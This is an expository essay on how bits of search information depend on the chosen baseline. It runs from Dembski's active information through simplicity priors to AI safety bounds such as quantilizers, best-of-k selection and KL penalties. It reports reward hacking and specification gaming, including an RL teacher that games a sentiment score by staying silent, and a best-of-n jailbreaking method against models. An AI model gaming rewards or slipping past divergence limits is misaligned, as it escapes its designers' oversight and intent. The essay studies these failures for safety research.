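Dembski and Marks conclude that the missing bits come from the judge, and that it is wrong to describe evolutionary programs as creating new information. They ask researchers to publish both the difficulty of a problem under blind search and the active information in the method. They are right about the source of the bits in Dawkins's program, because its judge needs a copy of the target line to compare each string with. Publishing both numbers is also sensible for any search. The dispute is about what this way of counting bits implies when nobody wrote the target down.

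### Uniformity as a modelling assumption

In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that evolution by natural selection can do no better than blind search unless somebody has fitted the search method or the fitness landscape to the target. Häggström replied that the theorem applies only if the landscape looks like a random draw from all possible landscapes, and that real fitness landscapes look nothing like that.

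Under a uniform distribution over landscapes, the fitness of a DNA sequence is independent of every other sequence's, including those that differ from it by one letter. Changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would then be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. Häggström observes that, given the human mutation rate, none of us would be alive. In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which he calls clustering, and local search works largely because of it. He thinks clustering can be explained without a designer, since similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature.

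*How objective is objective Bayesianism*, Häggström's review of a philosophy book, gives a simpler example of how much a uniform distribution assumes. Suppose an observer believes that every black-and-white image of a million by a million pixels is equally likely. Each pixel is then an independent coin flip, so the observer is almost certain that the next image will look plain grey. Even after seeing that three quarters of the image is solid black, the observer still expects the last quarter to look grey.

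Dembski and Marks defend uniformity with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, by which someone with no prior knowledge must treat all events as equally probable. In a conference paper the same year, they added that the assumption is conserved under mapping. This holds when the mapping relabels a finite set of outcomes one for one, but fails when a new description splits or merges them. In an example from Häggström's review, a physician knows only that the probability of an illness lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Spreading belief as evenly as possible between "ill" and "healthy" gives 0.4 for "ill". Dividing "healthy" into "susceptible" and "immune" lowers it to 1/3, though the evidence is the same.

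Wolpert and Macready's own paper contains a better defence. Their result still holds if one averages over all the ways of weighting problems instead of over the problems themselves. Justifying a method therefore requires knowing which structure real problems have, not just that they have some. This is correct, but the second average again treats every weighting alike, so the same objection applies to it. The objection also applies to *The Search for a Search* (2010), in which Dembski and Marks set out to measure how much information it takes to find a good search method.

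A critic quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) said that scientists judge a model by how well it predicts and describes, not by how far it departs from a uniform distribution. Dembski was still making his argument in January 2026, when he began a four-part conversation about the conservation of information on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future (*Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information*, 2026).

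Häggström's objection does not affect p, the probability that random typing would produce the Hamlet line. That probability corresponds to 133 bits whatever landscapes are like. But this doesn't show that the active information must have come from a programmer, because a method can also get it from regularities in the world.

### Sliding between two baselines

Elsberry and Shallit make a different complaint, that Dembski's book switches between baselines. Dembski usually calculates with a uniform distribution when an intelligent agent is involved, and from the event's causal history (the process that produced it) when none is. He uses both for the Hamlet line. In one passage he treats it as having no complexity, because the program reaches it with probability 1, and in another he gives it a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁰. Each figure is correct for its baseline, but an author who switches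 between baselines can pick whichever answer suits the argument.

Elsberry and Shallit also show how much the choice of distribution matters for a fictional radio signal that Dembski discusses, a string of 1,000 binary digits that encodes prime numbers as blocks of ones. If both digits are equally likely, the string's surprisal is 1,000 bits. If ones are as common as they are in the string, it is about 158 bits. If the source sends 24 randomly chosen primes below 100, it is about 111 bits. Dembski infers design when a specified event has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, which is a surprisal above about 498 bits, so the signal passes his test only under the first assumption. The two smaller figures benefit from hindsight, since they took the frequencies and the number 24 from the string.

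They consider the causal-history reading the only mathematically sound one, but it requires knowing how the event came about, and Dembski wants to reason about events whose history is unknown. Active information separates the readings, because p comes from blind search and q from the method used, but it leaves open what p should be. Dembski and Marks compare their baseline with the reference level of a decibel scale and accept that others can be used.

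### Weighting by program length

To define the simplicity prior exactly, take a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and use coin flips as the program. The probability of an output x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), taken over all programs p that print x,

with lengths in bits. A program of 20 bits contributes about one in a million. The machine's language must not allow one program to be the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability at or below 1.

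The simplicity prior looks less arbitrary than counting outcomes. Giving the printer in Armstrong's example more digits hardly changes the number of bits credited for printing 0, because the program that prints 0 is as short as before. The prior also covers every baseline that a computer could calculate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an equivalent construction, a weighted mixture of all such distributions in which the simpler ones weigh more. The bits under the simplicity prior can therefore exceed the bits under any computable baseline by at most about the length of that baseline's description.

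A simplicity-weighted baseline assigns a string at most slightly more bits than the uniform distribution does, because a program can always list the string's characters one by one. It can also assign far fewer. But the limit on extra bits is weak when the comparison is with a baseline that takes many bits to describe, such as a trained language model, which may take billions.

Elsberry and Shallit discuss Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey county official who was required to assign the order of parties on the ballot fairly and put his own party, the Democrats, first in 40 of 41 elections. With a fair coin, the probability of at least 40 Democratic firsts is 42 in 2⁴¹, which is 35.6 bits. Elsberry and Shallit suppose for the sake of argument that a program of at most 10 bits can print such a record. Under a simplicity prior, the record is then worth at most about 10 bits, because putting the same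 party first almost every time is a simple rule. The fair coin is the right baseline for asking whether Caputo drew lots honestly, while the simplicity prior measures how surprising the record is if any simple process might have produced it.

### How much depends on the machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. If a program of c bits lets machine U imitate machine V, then every program for V runs on U with c extra bits, so U gives each output at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V gives it. The bits credited under U therefore exceed the bits credited under V by at most c on any task. In the other direction, the limit is the length of the program that lets V imitate U. Mathematicians call this result the invariance theorem.

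The constant does not grow with the task, but it may be large. If the imitating program takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the choice of machine changes a million-bit result by less than 1%, but the theorem's bound is almost useless for the 133-bit phrase. There is also no general way to compute the length of the shortest program. Compressing a string gives only an upper limit, which also depends on the machine.

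Hibbard showed how far someone can exploit this freedom. His target was a measure of machine intelligence from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent by the reward it earns in every computable environment:

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (expected reward in μ), taken over all environments μ,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ. The measure replaces the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorem with simplicity weights. Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

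*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) constructs a new machine from any chosen environment and any ordinary machine. The new machine computes the chosen environment when its program is the single digit 1. For anything else, it requires a program for the ordinary machine with a row of extra zeros in front. With 21 zeros, the chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2 and all the others together get less than a millionth. An agent's intelligence is then half its reward in that one environment, to within a millionth. The same construction works on strings, so if the program "1" prints the Hamlet line, the line is worth 1 bit instead of about 133.

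Hibbard also proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure. If environments never repeat a state and all environments of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score. Simplicity weights, if the reference machine can be chosen freely, can reduce the comparison to performance in one environment. He also questioned whether simpler environments should get more weight. Shorter programs are better as answers to a problem, but in this measure the programs are the problems, and longer ones are harder.

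Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected reward under a simplicity prior. For any computable policy, or way of behaving, they constructed a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the policy but never yields any reward again after the first departure. With their formula and a threshold of 0.01, this environment has about 99% of the weight. The environment looks normal until the first departure, so an agent that never departs never sees evidence against it. AIXI expects a reward below 0.01 from departing, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it conforms as long as it expects more than that from conforming. With a suitable choice of machine for the scoring, AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum, and any computable policy close to the maximum.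 Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

Another of their machines makes every action equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime, so all policies tie, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. They admit that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the number of steps in the agent's life. One possible defence is therefore to use only natural machines. Legg and Hutter reported that the ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to the choice of natural machine, which supports this defence, but only for simple agents. It is also hard to say which machines are natural. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike considers accepting only machines that a short program can imitate on a reference machine, but objects that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

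A bit count is less sensitive than an intelligence score to the choice of reference machine because it is a logarithm. If a new machine makes an outcome two million times less probable, the count rises by about 21 bits, while the same factor reduces an intelligence score of 1/2 to less than a millionth. Changing the machine, like changing any baseline, can still reorder results from different tasks, and no theorem rules this out for two ordinary programming languages.

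Hibbard's remedy was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with limits on program length and numbers built in. Short programs in such a language tend to behave smoothly, as the physical world does, so an agent can learn from similar cases. The choice deliberately favours worlds like ours, for much the same reason that Häggström preferred clustered landscapes to uniform ones.

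## What can be proved about safety from each baseline

Uniform strings and short programs are attractive baselines because they favour nobody, but that doesn't show that a typical random string or short program is safe to act on. People have better grounds for trusting an experienced nurse or a careful engineer, whose routine decisions have a track record. If a search departs from that routine by only a few bits, it can't be much more likely than they are to cause a disaster. A bit count can therefore limit risk only when it measures distance from a distribution that people already trust to avoid the harm in question.

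The reasoning takes one line. Let P be the trusted baseline, R the distribution that the search produces, and H any set of harmful outcomes. If R never makes a single outcome more than M times as probable as P makes it, then adding up the outcomes in H gives

R(H) ≤ M × P(H)

The inequality holds for every possible H at once, so nobody has to list the harms in advance. It also holds for baselines that nobody trusts, but it is useless there. The 200-token function in the opening section may be credited with as many as 3,322 bits against uniform strings, and a factor of 2³³²² is so large that the inequality would allow any 200-token string, harmful or not, to be produced with certainty.

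### Picking at random from the best fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent designed to keep M small. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a baseline by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. Each action in that fraction gets its baseline probability divided by q, and every other action gets zero. M is therefore 1/q, and the agent uses log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

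The same factor limits expected costs. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times the baseline's, and one that picks from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times the baseline's.

Each bit of selection can at most double a harm's probability, which lowers its surprisal by one bit. Suppose a harm has a probability of one in a million under the baseline, a surprisal of 19.9 bits. Ten bits of selection multiply its probability by at most 1,024, to about 0.1%. Twenty bits multiply it by up to 1,048,576, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless.

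Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves more expected utility. Suppose a strategy's expected cost must never exceed 1/q times the baseline's, whatever the costs turn out to be. If only one action, a, has a cost, the baseline incurs it with probability P(a) and the strategy with probability R(a), so R(a) can be at most P(a)/q. The same argument caps the probability of every other action. The strategy with the most expected utility under those caps is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

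The bound depends on how the agent selects its action as well as on how good the result is. An agent that accepts any result in the top 1/1,024 also earns at least 10 bits of search. But it might always take the same bizarre action, one with a one-in-a-billion chance under the baseline, which would make M a billion. MIRI raises this objection to agents that merely aim for "good enough", since building a ruthless maximizer is one effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if its baseline gives that action a tiny probability.

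The bound loosens quickly over repeated decisions. If an agent picks from the top eighth of actions in each of two decisions, it can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the baseline. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share a minute, and its baseline is a fair coin flip. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the baseline. But a million choices can encode a million bits, and if another computer stores them in a file and runs it, the program could launch any software that fits. Limiting each step separately does not prevent this, so the limit has to cover the whole run.

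MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If a normal working day carries large hidden chances of both good and bad effects, the quantilizer may multiply the bad effects without keeping the good ones that balanced them.

### Early tests with human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the bound helps and tried quantilizers on three games. Specification-gaming means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way the designer didn't want. Carey splits the designer's true reward into the stated reward and a hidden part, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k points on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part can only subtract points, a quantilizer over the demonstrations guarantees a true reward of at least

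(average stated reward of the best fraction q) − k/q

Suppose, hypothetically, that the demonstrations average 50 points, their top 10% average 70, their top 1% average 90, and k is 1. Plain imitation then guarantees 49 points, imitating the top 10% guarantees 60, and imitating the top 1% guarantees −10. A smaller q improves the guarantee only if it raises the average by more than it raises k/q.

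The guarantee disappears under other assumptions. If hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good but losses are limited, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than anything between them. If hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Each of Carey's games had a misleading stated reward. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, the agent earned reward for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for moving forward and staying up. In Video Pinball, the stated reward was the score, but the designer disliked a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the best fraction of these demonstrations and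 compared the results with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize reward by trial and error.

In all three games, the reinforcement learners earned high stated rewards and low true ones, and the quantilizers beat them. In Hopper, the quantilizer that copied the top 1% also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, which is accurate only for the reinforcement learners.

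The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because the trick could only lose points there. The poor result in that game may be due to the small amount of data, since 1% of 380 demonstrations is about four games. Carey also points out that the networks only approximate a quantilizer, so they may do worse than the guarantee. The tests are useful evidence that staying near human play prevents the worst gaming, but they provide little evidence about rare harms, which nobody could have observed in a few hundred games.

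### Keeping the best of k

Best-of-k selection, which draws k candidates and keeps the one a judge ranks highest, has a similar bound. Choosing among k samples can make any outcome, good or harmful, at most k times as likely. With eight candidates, a one-in-a-million harm rises to at most eight in a million, even if the judge is malicious and picks a harmful candidate whenever there is one. An online comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* connects the two methods, suggesting that one could approximate a quantilizer by sampling from a language model that has had no reinforcement learning, provided one trusts the model to predict the safe distribution correctly.

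Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-k selection produces y with probability

F(y)^k − F⁻(y)^k

The difference between F(y) and F⁻(y) is the baseline probability of y. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the power k multiplies the difference between them by at most k, so no output becomes more than k times as likely as it was under the baseline.

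The factor limits an attacker too. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-n selection for jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who samples 10,000 answers and keeps the worst will get a forbidden one about 63% of the time. The attacker, whom the developer doesn't control, has then applied about 13 bits of selection.

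The KL divergence of best-of-k selection from the baseline is smaller than log₂ k. Suppose the scores are continuous, and let u be the fraction of the baseline that scores below the selected candidate. A single sample has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of k has density k·u^(k−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL divergence = log₂ k − (1 − 1/k) / ln 2

in bits, which for k = 8 is 3 − 1.26, or about 1.74. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 has the same factor of 8 but diverges by the full 3 bits, because it never picks from the lower seven eighths.

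Many papers had used this formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Always returning the good one is only 1 bit from the baseline, and no number of samples lets the judge do better. For 1,024 samples, the formula gives about 8.6 bits. The formula is nearly exact when each output is improbable, which is usually true of long texts. With k samples, if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2k(k−1)δ nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

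*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a method in which the number of candidates is random. By a union bound, the probability of a harmful output is at most the average number of candidates times the probability that a single draw is harmful. With an average of eight candidates, the paper's formula gives a KL divergence of about 1.59 bits. The method is useful because it comes very close to the distribution that gets the most stated reward for a given KL divergence, and that distribution is hard to calculate directly.

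A limit on KL divergence is a much weaker safeguard than a limit on the factor M, even when both are the same number of bits. KL divergence is an average, so a process can follow the baseline much of the time and use its whole KL allowance in the remaining cases. The table gives the highest probability a harm can reach if its baseline probability is one in a million.

| Limit, in bits | If the limit applies to the factor M | If the limit applies to KL divergence |
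|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0008% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 20 | no bound | no bound |

The last column treats the outcome as either harm or no harm. A process that causes the harm 55% of the time diverges from the baseline by about 10 bits, which is 0.55 × 19.9 (about 11 bits) minus about 1 bit for the uncertainty in whether it causes the harm. Best-of-8 selection diverges by only 1.74 bits. That figure alone would allow an 11% chance of harm, but best-of-8 selection is safer than this because it can multiply the baseline probability of harm by at most 8.

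### When the baseline is short programs

A quantilizer over a simplicity prior, which favours the outputs of short programs, is hard to distinguish from a perfect optimizer restricted to short outputs. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ and an optimizer limited to n bits of output do equally well at any goal, up to a fixed number of extra bits.

1. Suppose the optimizer's best strategy takes n bits to write down. The prior gives that strategy a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q therefore has room only for that strategy and others that are at least as good.
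2. In the other direction, use a fixed pseudo-random generator to list strategies drawn from the prior. About one in 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first 10 × 2ⁿ entries almost certainly include one. Naming its position takes n bits, about 3 more for the factor of 10, and a fixed number to describe the generator.

The factor of 1/q still limits every harm, but the limit is useful only if the harm is improbable under the prior. An instruction such as "search all plans and carry out the one with the highest score" may be a very short program, while a useful plan for a particular hospital may be a long one because it contains a lot of local detail. An agent with enough bits to reach the useful plan could also reach the dangerous search. The person who proposed the equivalence saw it as a reason to give up on quantilizers, since MIRI had already rejected the idea of making AI safe by restricting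 what it can output.

The second half of the proof, however, works for any baseline, because n bits are always enough to pick out one of about 2ⁿ samples. If the samples are actions a particular person might take, a powerful system with two bits of output can choose among only about four of them. If the samples come from a simplicity prior, the system chooses among short programs, which nobody has reason to trust.

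### When the baseline is a learned imitation of a person

A human baseline seems to solve the problem if we can get a distribution we trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely safe, and then asks where trusted distributions come from. For a language model, the usual source is a neural network trained to predict what people write.

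Quantilizers can also run into trouble when the model predicts a person too well. If the model is 99.9% sure what the person will do next, a quantilizer with 10 bits of selection picks from less than 0.1% of the probability, so it can pick entirely from the other actions. Those actions may reflect the model's mistakes more than anything the person would consider.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this worry, starting from the fact that closeness in KL divergence doesn't carry over from one pair of distributions to another. Suppose a trusted person never presses a red button, and an imitation of that person presses it once in a thousand times. The person is only 0.0014 bits from the imitation. An agent that copies the imitation is 0 bits from it but infinitely far from the person, because the agent sometimes does what the person never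 does. Training penalizes an imitation heavily for leaving out things that people do, but hardly at all for adding things that they don't.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the person by the length of its program. An agent tries to earn a utility U, which is only a rough version of what its designers want, while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. Let E be a kind of event that has never happened before, and let v be any utility below the maximum. The theorem is that, once E happens, there is a policy that earns more than v and diverges from the imitator for the rest of its run by at most about

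Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

where K is the length of the shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, vξ is v multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The proof runs as follows.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves. Write a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy that earns more than v.
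2. The copy needs at most Δ more bits of program, so the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. As long as E has not happened, the original and the copy make the same predictions, so no amount of evidence changes their relative weights.
4. When E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's probability is therefore on the high-scoring policy. An agent can switch to that policy for at most Δ bits.

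The quantilizer's inequality still holds when the baseline is an imitation of a person, but it uses the imitation's probabilities, and the imitation may give a meaningful chance to something the person would never do.

More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to a human life, where the simplest new event of the past month was more complex than those of the second month of life, but not by much. Similarly, self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions even after enormous amounts of driving.

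The argument assumes that a near-maximal score is dangerous, as it would be for an agent that can seize control of its own reward. It also assumes an imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that their ideal imitator is just very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that approach it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how closely a real network follows the pattern, so they ran an experiment to test this.

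Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the open language model Mixtral as the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and these scores were the teacher's reward. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from Mixtral, and strictly limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token episode to 10 nats (14.4 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (28.9 bits) in others.

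The trained teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent teacher can collect many of these in one episode. The agent used most of its KL allowance early on to establish the silence. Continuing it then added very little KL, because Mixtral predicts that a pattern will continue. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

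A policy that always did one thing could stay within 10 nats only if the model gave that thing a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible, though they didn't measure it, that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real people than from the model. The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent hadn't learned enough. Silence was easy to describe for reasons unrelated to its high score, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that high-scoring policies are usually simple. It does support the claim that an agent can push an imitation into a simple pattern and stay there using few nats.

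The work of Cohen and colleagues also shows that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total allowance the same, empty replies were about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. An agent allowed 0.01 bits of divergence per token can accumulate 100 bits over 10,000 tokens.

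Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can weaken the safety guarantee. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A limit of 1% would let an agent raise the probability of a harm from one in a billion to about 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the flawed utility, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from doing anything that has zero probability under the baseline.

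### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and assigns each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. For example, if one of two remaining hypotheses predicts "treat" at 90% and "wait" at 10%, and the other predicts them at 60% and 40%, the imitator gives "treat" 60% and "wait" 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it takes no action and asks a person.

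If the set includes the true description of the person, the imitator never makes an action more probable than the person does. An agent within b bits of the imitator is then also within b bits of the person, and it has zero probability of doing anything the person would never do. The true description stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for leaving the set is below δ times the description's initial weight.

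The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops to ask for help. An earlier result shows that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking stays finite however long it runs, so the probability can exceed 10% only a finite number of times. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so nobody has tested it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might share a blind spot. They also accept that tying a system to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

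### Penalties around a base policy

Developers more often charge a price for divergence than set a strict limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot, maximizes a learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact optimum:

new probability of x = (base probability of x) × exp(reward of x / β) / Z

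where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the penalty, the optimum is to produce only the single highest-scoring text.

If rewards have a limited range, this formula implies a quantilizer-style bound, because no text becomes more than exp(range / β) times as likely as under the baseline. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, or 14.4 bits, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline rises to at most 2.2%. If rewards have no upper limit, the formula gives no such bound.

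Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a score of 30,000 to a text that the base model produces with probability one in a billion. A policy that produces that text 1% of the time raises the average reward by 300 but diverges from the base model by only 0.22 bits. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to better results. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

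Another approach is to train the reward model to give low scores when it is uncertain. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved training with an ordinary reward model, but that policies trained with a pessimistic one did better without the penalty. These results concern average quality. Without a limit on divergence, the base model no longer bounds the probability of a rare harm, so safety against that harm depends on whether the reward model also gives it a low score.

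Recent theory has moved back towards limiting the factor M. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that plain best-of-N selection is as good as any method at winning comparisons if someone chooses N well, but that it remains open to reward hacking, where the system exploits errors in the judge. The proposed remedy penalizes the E_M-divergence, which adds up only the probability in excess of M times the baseline:

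E_M(R‖P) = Σ max(R(x) − M × P(x), 0), taken over all outputs x

If a search never makes an output more than M times as likely as it is under the reference distribution P, it meets the quantilizer's condition with M = 1/q, and any harm H has a probability of at most M × P(H). If the outputs that exceed this limit have a small total probability e, the bound becomes M × P(H) + e. For example, a one-in-a-million harm has a probability of at most 0.11% when M = 1,000 and e = 0.01%. According to the same work, the penalized method keeps improving as N grows, whereas the plain method eventually gets worse.

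Besides the risk of rare disasters, a search loses quality because its judge makes ordinary errors, and the loss grows with the distance from the baseline. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower limit that holds for any method in the worst case. The shortfall in true reward is at least proportional to √(C × ε²), where ε is the typical error of the reward model and C measures how thinly the base model covers the target policy. C is usually defined as the average, over the target policy's outputs, of how many times more likely that policy makes them than the base model does. If the target policy is the base model restricted to a target region, C is 2 to the power of the number of bits, so the lower limit doubles with every 2 bits of search. The same paper adds random noise to the judge's scores, mainly to protect the people whose data trained the reward model, and proves that the noise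 also caps how much the system can gain from the judge's errors.

All of these bounds need a figure for how often the trusted baseline does harm. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) estimate it from data in *Conformal Policy Control*. They use examples of a safe policy's behaviour to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it while keeping the risk below a level the user sets. The guarantee holds with a finite number of examples and doesn't require the user to have the right model of the world. In experiments ranging from question answering to biomolecule design, the new policy could explore safely from the start, which sometimes improved its performance.

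The method suits risks that a user can observe, such as a 5% rate of wrong answers. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in a million examples takes about three million examples in which it never occurs. For harms that rare, people usually trust the baseline because of what they know about the person or process behind it, but a learned imitation does not automatically deserve the same trust.

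## Measured probabilities of texts and solutions under language models

The safety bounds need a distribution over outputs, and for text the obvious source is a predictor of human writing. Such a predictor gives ordinary text far more probability than a uniform distribution does, and researchers have been measuring the gap since 1951.

### Shannon's guessing game

That year Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. This entropy is the average surprisal of the next letter for a predictor who knows the true probabilities. He used the same 27 symbols as the Hamlet example, which carry about 4.75 bits each if all are equally likely.

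English speakers implicitly know a great deal about the true probabilities of English text, though nobody can write them down. Shannon showed a person part of an unfamiliar text, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser needed one guess for 79 symbols, two for 8, and more than five for 8. For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 extracts of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the guesser consult a dictionary and tables of common letters and words. In a further test with 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

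To turn guesses into bits, let qᵢ be the share of letters that took i guesses. Shannon proved that

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper limit holds because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the text from the guess counts alone. The lower limit is the entropy of the most predictable language that could produce those counts, in which a few letters are equally likely at each point and the rest are impossible. For example, if 80% of letters took one guess and 20% took two, the limits would be 0.4 and 0.72 bits per letter.

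Shannon's limits were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter with no context, and 0.6 and 1.3 with 100 letters of context. At 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, 1,000 characters carry 600 to 1,300 bits, compared with 4,755 under the uniform distribution. Replacing the uniform distribution with a good reader's expectations therefore removes 3,455 to 4,155 bits before any search.

The lower limit is less secure than the upper one because the proof assumes a perfect guesser. Shannon concluded from rough calculations that the slack in the formula more than covers human mistakes, but he warned of considerable sampling error. Results from later online versions of the game agree with his range. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports about 1.20 bits per character for Ukrainian, compared with 1.22 for English in a 2019 study. The two human figures are almost the same, even though Ukrainian needs 34 symbols, which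 raises the uniform figure to 5.09 bits. Cheating and uneven effort affected both experiments, and more careful ones would probably give lower numbers.

### The same measurement with a language model

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the guessing game only requires ranking the letters, while language modelling requires estimating their probabilities. Shannon could only get a range for the entropy from the ranks. A language model gives a single number, its average surprisal on real text, which can't be lower than the true entropy because it equals the entropy plus the KL divergence of the real distribution from the model's.

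In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the surprisal of four models with one to eight billion parameters on web pages, encyclopedia articles and poems. With 100 characters of context, the models' surprisal was within Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English. Shannon had thought that the entropy levels off at about 100 characters, but the models' surprisal on web text was still falling slowly at 10,000, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. Poems had a higher surprisal per character, which did seem to level off.

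The number of bits for a text depends on how much preceding text the predictor has seen. A thousand characters in the middle of a long document usually carry fewer bits than the same characters on their own.

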